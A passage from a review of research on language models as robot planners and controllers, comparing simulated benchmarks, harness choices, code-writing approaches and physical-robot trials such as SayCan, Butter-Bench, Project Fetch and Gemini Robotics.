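Kimi K3 also declared a block-sweeping task complete at step 861 when it was not, then used its remaining 69 calls to move an empty arm up and down. Opus 5.5 solved the same task. DeepSeek made a similar mistake when it had to drive to a stove, judging from the image that it was already close enough. When the harness prompted it to continue, it moved a little and then sent commands to stand still for the last 105 steps. Prompting a model to continue does little if it still judges the task complete. Few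 of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues surveyed would reveal this fault.

Opus 5.5 stopped early for a different reason. It dropped a mug it was trying to hang, tried again, and with 35 steps left concluded, possibly correctly, that it did not have time to finish. It then returned the arm to its home position.

Yang and colleagues chose these episodes to show how failures happen. They did not classify all 387 failures, so the episodes don't show which kind is most common.

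### How much weight the scores can bear

Each model attempted each task once, so chance affects the ranking. GPT-6 Astra solved eight tasks that Opus 5.5 failed, and Opus 5.5 solved five that Astra failed, a difference that could easily arise between two equally good models.

The limits on calls that don't move the robot may also have favoured Astra. Yang and colleagues set the total limits for each task from records of Astra's runs and applied them to every model. Opus 5.5 writes more code and examines more images than Astra before it moves the robot. In the block-stacking task it reached the limit of 30 such calls at step 313, with one block placed. The recording continued past that point, and Opus finished the tower in 602 steps, fewer than the 635 that Astra needed. Opus also finished two other tasks after its cutoff, packing cans and putting two mugs on a shelf. If these three late successes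 counted, both models would have solved 16 tasks. Some limit is reasonable, because a robot has to act eventually, but limits based on one model's runs make Astra's three-task lead hard to interpret.

Pausing the physics while the model computes matters much more for real use. The robotics company Galbot measured the delay in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours. A real robot would have fallen over during the first call. Such delays are only an annoyance when stacking blocks, but for catching a ball or balancing, the scores measure what the model can compute while the simulation is paused.

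Some of the 63 unsolved tasks may also be impossible with the tools supplied. Yang and colleagues tested their checking programs, but they don't have a working solution for every task. They also give no human scores, so it is hard to compare a low score with what a skilled operator could have done through the same interface.

The researchers also switched off a RobotWorld feature in all 420 episodes. It lets the model write a short program that reads the sensors at every control step and chooses the next movement without calling the model again. This would probably help most with balance, where a reaction every few steps is too slow. Running the same tasks with the feature on and off would directly compare control code written by the model with single commands.

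### How the harness changes the score

Wang, Dang and colleagues (*JustRUA*, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the harness. They used GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-arm tasks that is also the source of 15 tasks in RobotWorld. Each task has a score from 0 to 100, often with partial credit. They started from the official harness and kept each change that helped at a reasonable cost, without using the test tasks.

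| Harness, each row adding to the one above | Score | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, which keeps only the latest images | 29.7 | not given |
| Keeps every image from the episode | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stops each motion after 20 control steps (0.8 seconds) | 38.0 | $4.94 |
| Reports how far the fingers closed and how hard they press | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Adds a depth picture estimated from the camera image | 42.4 | $7.74 |
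| Lets the model run code, with no limit on its decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

The 20-step limit helped because the motion planner occasionally swung the arm wildly, and the limit let the model see the swing and correct it. The estimated depth pictures were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they reduced the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in the 42 episodes the team reviewed on video. The pictures correctly showed which objects were nearer, and that seems to have been enough.

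The model used code almost entirely for geometry. In one task, it had to put three tubes into a rack. It calculated where the line of sight through a tube's pixels met the table and sent the gripper there. It later located the holes in the same way from two cameras, and it placed all three tubes. With depth images alone, it had scored 40 on the same layout, and all five models failed the tube task in RobotWorld. A current model with a better harness could therefore solve at least one of RobotWorld's 63 unsolved tasks.

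The last row changes two things at once, and an earlier trial suggests that removing the limit accounts for part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues let the model request up to four moves per decision, its score rose from 38.0 to 42.0, mostly because a few long episodes no longer ran out of decisions. They ran each version only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

When Wang and colleagues gave the model named skills such as "pick", "transport" and "hand over" in place of plain positions, its score fell from 38.0 to 34.6. The model used the skills in most of its calls, moved its cameras more than three times as often and dropped more objects. Showing it pictures of an expert's successful attempt changed its behaviour but did not clearly change its score.

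With the best harness, GPT-6 Astra still scored below 50 on 21 of the 42 tasks in a single round. The team's review of those failures found one or more causes for each. The most common, in eight tasks, was a plan that did not suit the arm. In six the arm knocked something over, in six an object slipped from the grip, and in five the instructions or the scoring seemed to be at fault. One task required turning over a game tile and adding it to a row. A single arm cannot do both, but the model never planned to pass the tile to the other arm. After seeing an expert do so, it copied the handover but knocked the row over while pushing the tile into place. Fixing a planning error often exposed a control error in this way.

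### Writing a program to control the robot

A model can also write a program that looks for the object, calculates a grasp and moves the arm in one run. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this and how much they rely on human-written functions. Earlier systems of this kind had looked impressive, but some supplied a function that stacked a list of objects in order, which left the model little to do.

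Fu and colleagues gave 12 models seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials of each task at each of several levels of help. In the four levels where the model writes one program and gets no second attempt, the help decreases step by step:

| Level | Functions supplied | Where objects are |
|---|---|---|
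| S1 | High-level functions written by people | Exact positions from the simulator |
| S2 | High-level functions written by people | Found from camera images |
| S3 | Basic tools, with examples of their use | Found from camera images |
| S4 | Basic tools, described but without examples | Found from camera images |

The basic tools include one that outlines a named object in an image and one that calculates the joint angles for a gripper position. The model has to combine several of these tools correctly to do what a single high-level function does.

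Average success fell at each level from S1 to S4. At S4, no model matched the programs that seven of the researchers wrote with the same tools, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials. The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because they could test and debug their programs while the models had one attempt.

Nearly all the models did better when they could see error messages and printed output and then write more code. Adding a camera image after each turn made them do worse than with the text alone, much as a picture of the board did in Spatial-Gym. They did best when a separate VLM looked at the image and described in words what had changed. The 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra's use of images in RoboDojo suggests that this weakness with images has since shrunk.

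Fu and colleagues combined the helpful features in a system called CaP-Agent0. It uses the written descriptions, asks for several candidate programs at each turn and merges them, and draws on nine helper functions that models wrote in earlier successful attempts. With only the basic tools, it matched or beat the researchers' programs on four of the seven tasks. In the BEHAVIOR simulator, it picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for the human-written program and 24% for a model at level S3.

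The system did less well on LIBERO-PRO, which tests whether a robot copes with changes. Averaged over three groups of tasks, it succeeded in 20% of trials when objects had swapped places, and the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 25%. When the instruction named a different object, the system succeeded in 16% and π0.5 in under 1%. π0.5 had learned particular movements and mostly repeated them whatever the instruction.

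EmbodiedSWE, by Shen and colleagues (2026), applies the same approach to longer tasks. According to Yang and colleagues, coding agents write complete programs for dexterous hands and mobile robots, and control the robots only through those programs.

In *CaP-X*, Fu and colleagues found that ready-made functions helped, and in *JustRUA*, Wang and colleagues found that named skills did not, but the two results are compatible. The high-level functions in *CaP-X* found objects and worked out grasps, which the models did badly by themselves. The named skills in *JustRUA* only grouped movements that the model could already request, with no new control code behind them. The model's own code for calculating positions did help there. A supplied skill seems to be useful when it does something that the model can't do.

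In Galbot's study, GPT-6 Astra and π0.5, a vision-language-action model, together solved 48% of a subset of RoboDojo tasks. Astra corrected the target and set up the contact, then π0.5 carried out the movement. When Astra controlled a hand directly, it struggled to coordinate finger contacts. It also beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks, but it relied on ready-made controllers to keep the robot balanced.

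Models can sometimes write controllers for simulated robots. *ControlHarbor* (2026) tested three coding models on 44 tasks in 330 sessions. A model's program matched a controller trained by reinforcement learning if the robot travelled a set distance and earned at least 90% of that controller's average reward. The programs met this standard in one of nine sessions with a hopping robot and three of nine with a simulated humanoid, but all three humanoid controllers failed when the motors were weaker than expected. When the task also required robustness, two of nine sessions produced a controller that passed the full set of tests, although a controller trained under varied physics did not. The controllers from all nine sessions failed a separate test with a hard push, which another trained controller passed.

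### Newer models and other tests

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on RoboColiseum. This benchmark gives credit for each completed part of a task, so its scores are much higher than RobotWorld's. The table compares the four models with Paimon, the highest-ranked trained robot policy on the benchmark's leaderboard, with all scores out of 100.

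| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Handling objects | Coping with disturbances | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| Paimon (trained policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

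All four general-purpose models beat the trained policy at spatial reasoning, and all except Gemini 4 Argon beat it at following instructions, but all four were much worse at handling objects. They scored between 67 and 100 at stacking blocks but zero at stacking bowls, although the plan is the same for both tasks. With the bowls, they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found a similar shortfall on RoboCasa GR1, where GPT-6 Astra did much worse than policies trained on robot data.

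When Huang and colleagues dropped camera frames, blocked part of the lens or added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the instruction tasks fell by 77 points and Opus 5.5's by 20.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, leads two newer and harder tests. In *WorldLeague* (2026), it achieved 13 of 60 goals and got no credit on 35. On the 59 tasks every system attempted, it achieved 12 goals, compared with 8 for OpenAI's Sol model, 7 for Astra and 3 each for the trained policies GR00T and π0.5. Together, the 13 systems achieved only 16 different goals. In a new season of *RoboColiseum* (2026), whose tasks demand precision, dexterous hands or whole-body control, Fable 5.2 scored 18.3 overall and π0.5 scored 11.2. No general-purpose model scored above 5.2 with dexterous hands.

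On simpler tasks, the best models succeed most of the time. GPT-6 Astra completed 185 of 240 episodes in *ManipScope* (2026), which mostly involve picking up an object and putting it somewhere. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had solved 1 of RobotWorld's 84 tasks, completed 58 of the 240 episodes. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra does not seem clearly better than its predecessor at these tasks. On 16 of the 48 scenes, with five attempts at each, each model succeeded in 59 of 80 episodes. Neither lifted a pot onto a pad, which Opus 5.5 did in two of five attempts.

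## Trials on physical robots

RobotWorld pauses its simulated physics while a model computes, which isn't possible with a physical robot. A physical robot's camera images are also noisy, its gripper slips, and someone has to reset the room by hand after each attempt. Trials on physical robots are therefore few and small, but in them a plan can fail for reasons that nobody thought to program into a simulator.

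### SayCan's two probabilities

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a Google robotics team connected the language model PaLM to a one-armed wheeled robot working in an office kitchen. PaLM took only text, so it had no information about the room. If someone reported a spilled drink, such a model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen had none.

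The team dealt with this by giving PaLM a fixed menu. The robot had a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". PaLM did not write a plan freely, but gave each skill's name a probability of being the next line of the answer. A second model, which learned by reinforcement learning, estimated from the camera image how likely each skill was to succeed at that moment. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product:

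score(skill) = P(right next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current scene)

Suppose someone asks for an apple while the robot faces an empty counter. PaLM might give "pick up the apple" a score of 0.5 and "find an apple" 0.3. The chance of success might be, say, 0.05 for picking up an apple that is not in view and 0.9 for going to look for one. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, which gives 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look. SayCan then adds that skill to the list of steps and repeats the calculation until "done" gets the highest score.

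The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so it ignores failures that make things worse, such as knocking the apple onto the floor. PaLM also wasn't told whether a skill had worked. The algorithm added each step to the list once the robot had tried it, so a failure could affect the next choice only through the second model's estimates. Ahn and colleagues name this as a limitation.

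### Planning and execution scored separately

Ahn and colleagues scored a robot's performance on 101 instructions in two ways. For planning success, three raters judged whether the chosen skills could carry out the instruction, even if the robot then failed to perform them. For execution success, three raters watched the robot and judged whether it had done what the person asked. A majority vote decided each score. An execution score alone would not distinguish a wrong plan from a physical error, such as dropping a can.

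The robot worked first in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and then in the real one. The table gives the percentage of instructions that succeeded.

| Type of instruction | Number | Mock kitchen, planned | Mock kitchen, executed | Real kitchen, planned | Real kitchen, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action ("Let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Vague noun ("Bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67 | 47 | 60 | 40 |
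| Vague verb ("Restock the rice chips on the far counter") | 15 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 73 |
| Exact wording ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 15 | 93 | 87 | 93 | 47 |
| Task already partly done | 11 | 64 | 55 | 64 | 55 |
| Requests written by the public | 15 | 87 | 87 | 73 | 60 |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73 | 47 | 73 | 47 |
| **All** | **101** | **84** | **74** | **81** | **60** |

(The rows for the real kitchen work out at 79% and 58%, slightly below the totals in the paper.)

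When SayCan moved from the mock kitchen to the real one, its planning success rate fell by 3 percentage points and its execution success rate by 14. If every successful run had a valid plan, bad plans account for 16 of the 26 points lost in the mock kitchen but only 19 of the 40 lost in the real one, and the rest were lost when the arm failed to carry out a valid plan. On the exactly worded instructions, the robot planned as well as it had in the mock kitchen but carried out barely half as many. When Ahn and colleagues later added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly and executed a third of them.

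Ahn and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time. Without the estimates of success, the planning success rate fell from 84% to 67%. On tasks that were already partly done, it fell from 64% to 18%, because PaLM alone could not tell what the robot had already achieved. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller model, while keeping the same skills gave success rates of 70% for planning and 61% for execution. They describe PaLM as halving the errors, which is about right for planning, where errors fell from 30% to 16%, but execution errors fell by only a third.

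"Do As I Can, Not As I Say" attributes 65% of the errors to the language model, PaLM, and 35% to the estimates of whether each skill would succeed. Neither category covers a failed grasp, so the split seems to concern only planning. Most failures on long tasks happened because PaLM stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple".

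SayCan is weak evidence about VLMs because its planning model received no images. Its separate scores for planning and execution are still a good example for later work, because they show that a better planner would have fixed at most about half of the failures in the real kitchen.

### A robot without an arm

Another way to keep an arm's errors out of the results is to use a robot without an arm. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, did this in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) with a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. At each turn the model received pictures and a map with a grid drawn over it, and chose one action, such as driving a set distance, turning, going to map coordinates, taking a photograph, sending a message to a person or returning to the charging dock.

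Sharrock and colleagues tested models on delivering butter in a home-like setting. They split the job into five parts and also tested the whole delivery, running each of these six tasks five times per model. Three people who had not seen the building or the tasks beforehand did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, so each run counts for 20 percentage points in a model's score.

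| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Say which package holds the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice that the person has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
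| Reach the kitchen in moves of 4 metres or less | 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole delivery, within 15 minutes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| **Average** | **40** | **37** | **30** | **27** | **23** | **7** | **95** |

The kitchen task comes closest to a pure test of planning, and its scores overstate how well the models did. They kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% to luck, because its failed attempts let the robot drift around a corner until it was within 4 metres of the goal. The whole delivery had no such distance limit, so the robot's ordinary navigation software could find the route, and four models did as well or better there.

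To notice that somebody is absent, a model must look at a picture of an empty desk and stop assuming that the map is right. No model did this in 30 runs. The waiting task is less clearly a test of planning. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, which is a mistake if nobody has taken the butter. But every model had been told that the staff were very busy and that it should ask questions only when necessary, and one of the three people also failed this task.

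Some failures came from misreading the scene or steering badly. Claude Opus 4.1 had already identified the right bag of groceries when it turned the robot for a better view. It overshot, turned back too far, lost track of where it was and gave up without answering. In testing, models mistook stairs for ramps, and one drove closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning and went over the edge. Another failure was unrelated to the tasks. When the battery ran low and the charging dock broke, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped planning and wrote pages of melodramatic text about failing to dock. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models.

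They conclude that training a model for robots did not help, since Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence is weak, because the two models succeeded in 8 and 12 of 30 runs, a difference that could easily be chance, and the robot model may be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap between the best model and the people is far too large to be chance. All six models date from 2025, and models have since become much better at navigating simulated buildings, so the scores are probably a poor guide to current ones.

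### Programming a robot dog

A language model can also help before the robot moves, by writing the program that will control it. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, had one day in August to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They were split at random into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Both teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and laser scanner and write a program to drive the robot. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

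The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, dropped the easiest method, and made no progress until the organisers gave them a hint. That team was faster at working out the robot's position and at writing a program to drive it, though the program was harder to use. Neither team's robot fetched the ball by itself.

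Some mistakes were specific to the physical setting. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The same team's program for recognising green balls at first failed when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

In a second round of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 tried each task three times on its own, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Claude Opus 4.1, the model from the first round, could not connect to the robot by itself.

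| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Same four tasks plus detecting the ball | not finished | 264 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and pushed the ball towards the start, but controlled the pushes badly. Pushing a ball is a closed-loop problem, because the robot has to see where the ball has rolled and correct the next push. People controlling the robot by hand managed this after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked.

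In ten months the model went from failing at the first step to finishing every step except the one that depends on feedback from a moving object. This is strong evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar hardware, but weaker evidence about planning, because the experiment's designers had already divided the job into tasks. Anthropic was also testing its own model, and the comparison rests on two teams of employees who use Claude every day, so the team without it may have been slower than other beginners would have been.

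### A planner that directs a VLA

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind now split the work between two models. A reasoning model plans and monitors, and a VLA moves the robot. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's version from July 2026, in which the reasoning model is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") and the VLA is Gemini Robotics 2. The pair works in a loop:

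1. ER 2 takes the person's request and a live video of the room, and decides on the next step.
2. It passes that step to the VLA in ordinary words.
3. The VLA turns the words and the camera images into movements.
4. ER 2 watches the video and decides whether the step has worked, needs another attempt or should give way to the next one.

SayCan divided the work similarly, but PaLM could choose only from a fixed list of skills, and the system had an estimate of each skill's chance of success. ER 2 can give any instruction, so it must itself assess whether the robot can carry it out. But unlike PaLM, it receives visual feedback on the result.

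The arrangement is also a response to the time models take to think. Sharrock and colleagues note that companies use planners much smaller than the best available models, in part to keep delays short; Figure's planner has 7 billion parameters. They argue that using smaller planners does little harm at present because tasks such as folding clothes depend mostly on the VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that works out the next step while the robot is still moving, so that the robot does not stop between steps. Scores from a large model that took 40 seconds over each decision in a simulator are therefore a poor guide to how well the planner in a working robot performs.

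### What Google DeepMind measured

Hansen and Xu's most useful test of ER 2 compares how well it and its predecessor, ER 1.6, direct a robot through a task. They ran the comparison with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a person moving the robot by remote control. When a person controls the robot, a failure is much more likely to be the planner's. ER 2 did better in all three setups, but the announcement shows the scores only in a chart, and its text does not name the tasks or give the number of attempts. A model card from Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the same charts.

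The other figures for ER 2 measure how well it monitored tasks on video. Besides judging how far a task had progressed, ER 2 had to identify the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for deciding when to start the next step, but perhaps not for stopping a pour before the cup overflows. Hansen and Xu do not report how often ER 2 noticed and corrected a failed step on a working robot, which is the purpose of the loop.

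The VLA's results depend heavily on the movement a task requires. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a company blog post reporting Google DeepMind's scores, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, though each task is a single step for a planner. It managed precise insertions in 89.6% of attempts and picked things up from the floor in 45.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, concludes from the company's figures that the robots are "still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks", and Parada concedes that speed and precision need more work.

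Google DeepMind released the next VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. The company tested it on more than 200 physical tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Success rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are hard to interpret without the baseline figures, since a rise from 20% to 40% and a rise from 50% to 100% are both gains of 100%.

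The strongest result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where an Apollo 2 humanoid made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The ER model kept track of the sequence, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time. The company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was running.

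If a mistake by either model spoils an attempt, a joint score of 96% means that each model was right at least 96% of the time. The planner's task was easy, though, because the line had already fixed the order. The planner only had to remember which bracket came next and notice if one was missed. The pilot is good evidence that the arrangement works for a fixed routine, but it does not show how the planner would handle an untidy kitchen and a vague request.

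The November release included one score for general-purpose reasoning without a robot arm, and it measured refusals. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, and ER 2 resisted 82%.

### Separating the planner's errors from the controller's

SayCan reported both a planning score and an execution score for the same attempts in 2022, but none of the 2026 results does. Adding this would take little extra work, since raters would need only a record of the steps the planner requested and videos of the runs. The scoring would be more complicated than in 2022, however, because a planner that can see may change its plan after a failure. Raters would have to judge each decision in light of what the camera showed at that moment.

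A second good method is to change one model and keep the other. Ahn and colleagues did this with PaLM and FLAN, and Hansen and Xu did it with two generations of ER. Neither study included a planner from another company or a symbolic planner. Testing the same VLA with several planners, and with a person typing the instructions, would show how many of the remaining failures a better planner could prevent.

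Butter-Bench is independent of the companies whose models it tests, and it isolates the planner by leaving out the VLA. However, its robot has a tray instead of arms, so the benchmark doesn't test how a planner decides what to attempt with an unreliable gripper or what to do when the gripper misses.

### What a few runs can prove

Trials on physical robots expose problems that a simulator's designers may not anticipate. A kitchen simulator is unlikely to include a false claim on a web forum about how to connect to the robot, a charging dock that breaks, or a ball the same colour as the floor. Butter-Bench's 15-minute limit covers both the model's reasoning time and the robot's driving time, whereas a simulator that pauses while the model reasons would hide the delay. When SayCan moved from the mock kitchen to the real one, its planning score barely changed but its execution score fell, which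 a test in a single simulated kitchen could not have shown.

The samples are small enough to mislead, however. A model that fails all five runs of a task could still have a true success rate of up to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on Butter-Bench over 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 25% to 58%. That range includes the averages of the next three models. The factory's 96% would be consistent with a true rate of 80% to 99% if it came from 25 attempts, and of 94% to 97% if it came from 500.

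The choice of tasks matters as much. Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 skills and used the ones that worked best and were easiest to combine. Butter-Bench used one kind of robot in a single building, and Project Fetch's organisers picked a job that would take about a day. Google DeepMind used a much larger set of 200 tasks, but it also chose them itself.

Running more trials would help, but it is expensive. Sharrock and colleagues ran 180 trials to test six models. They would have needed about 350 trials of each model to have a good chance of telling a planner that succeeds 40% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time.
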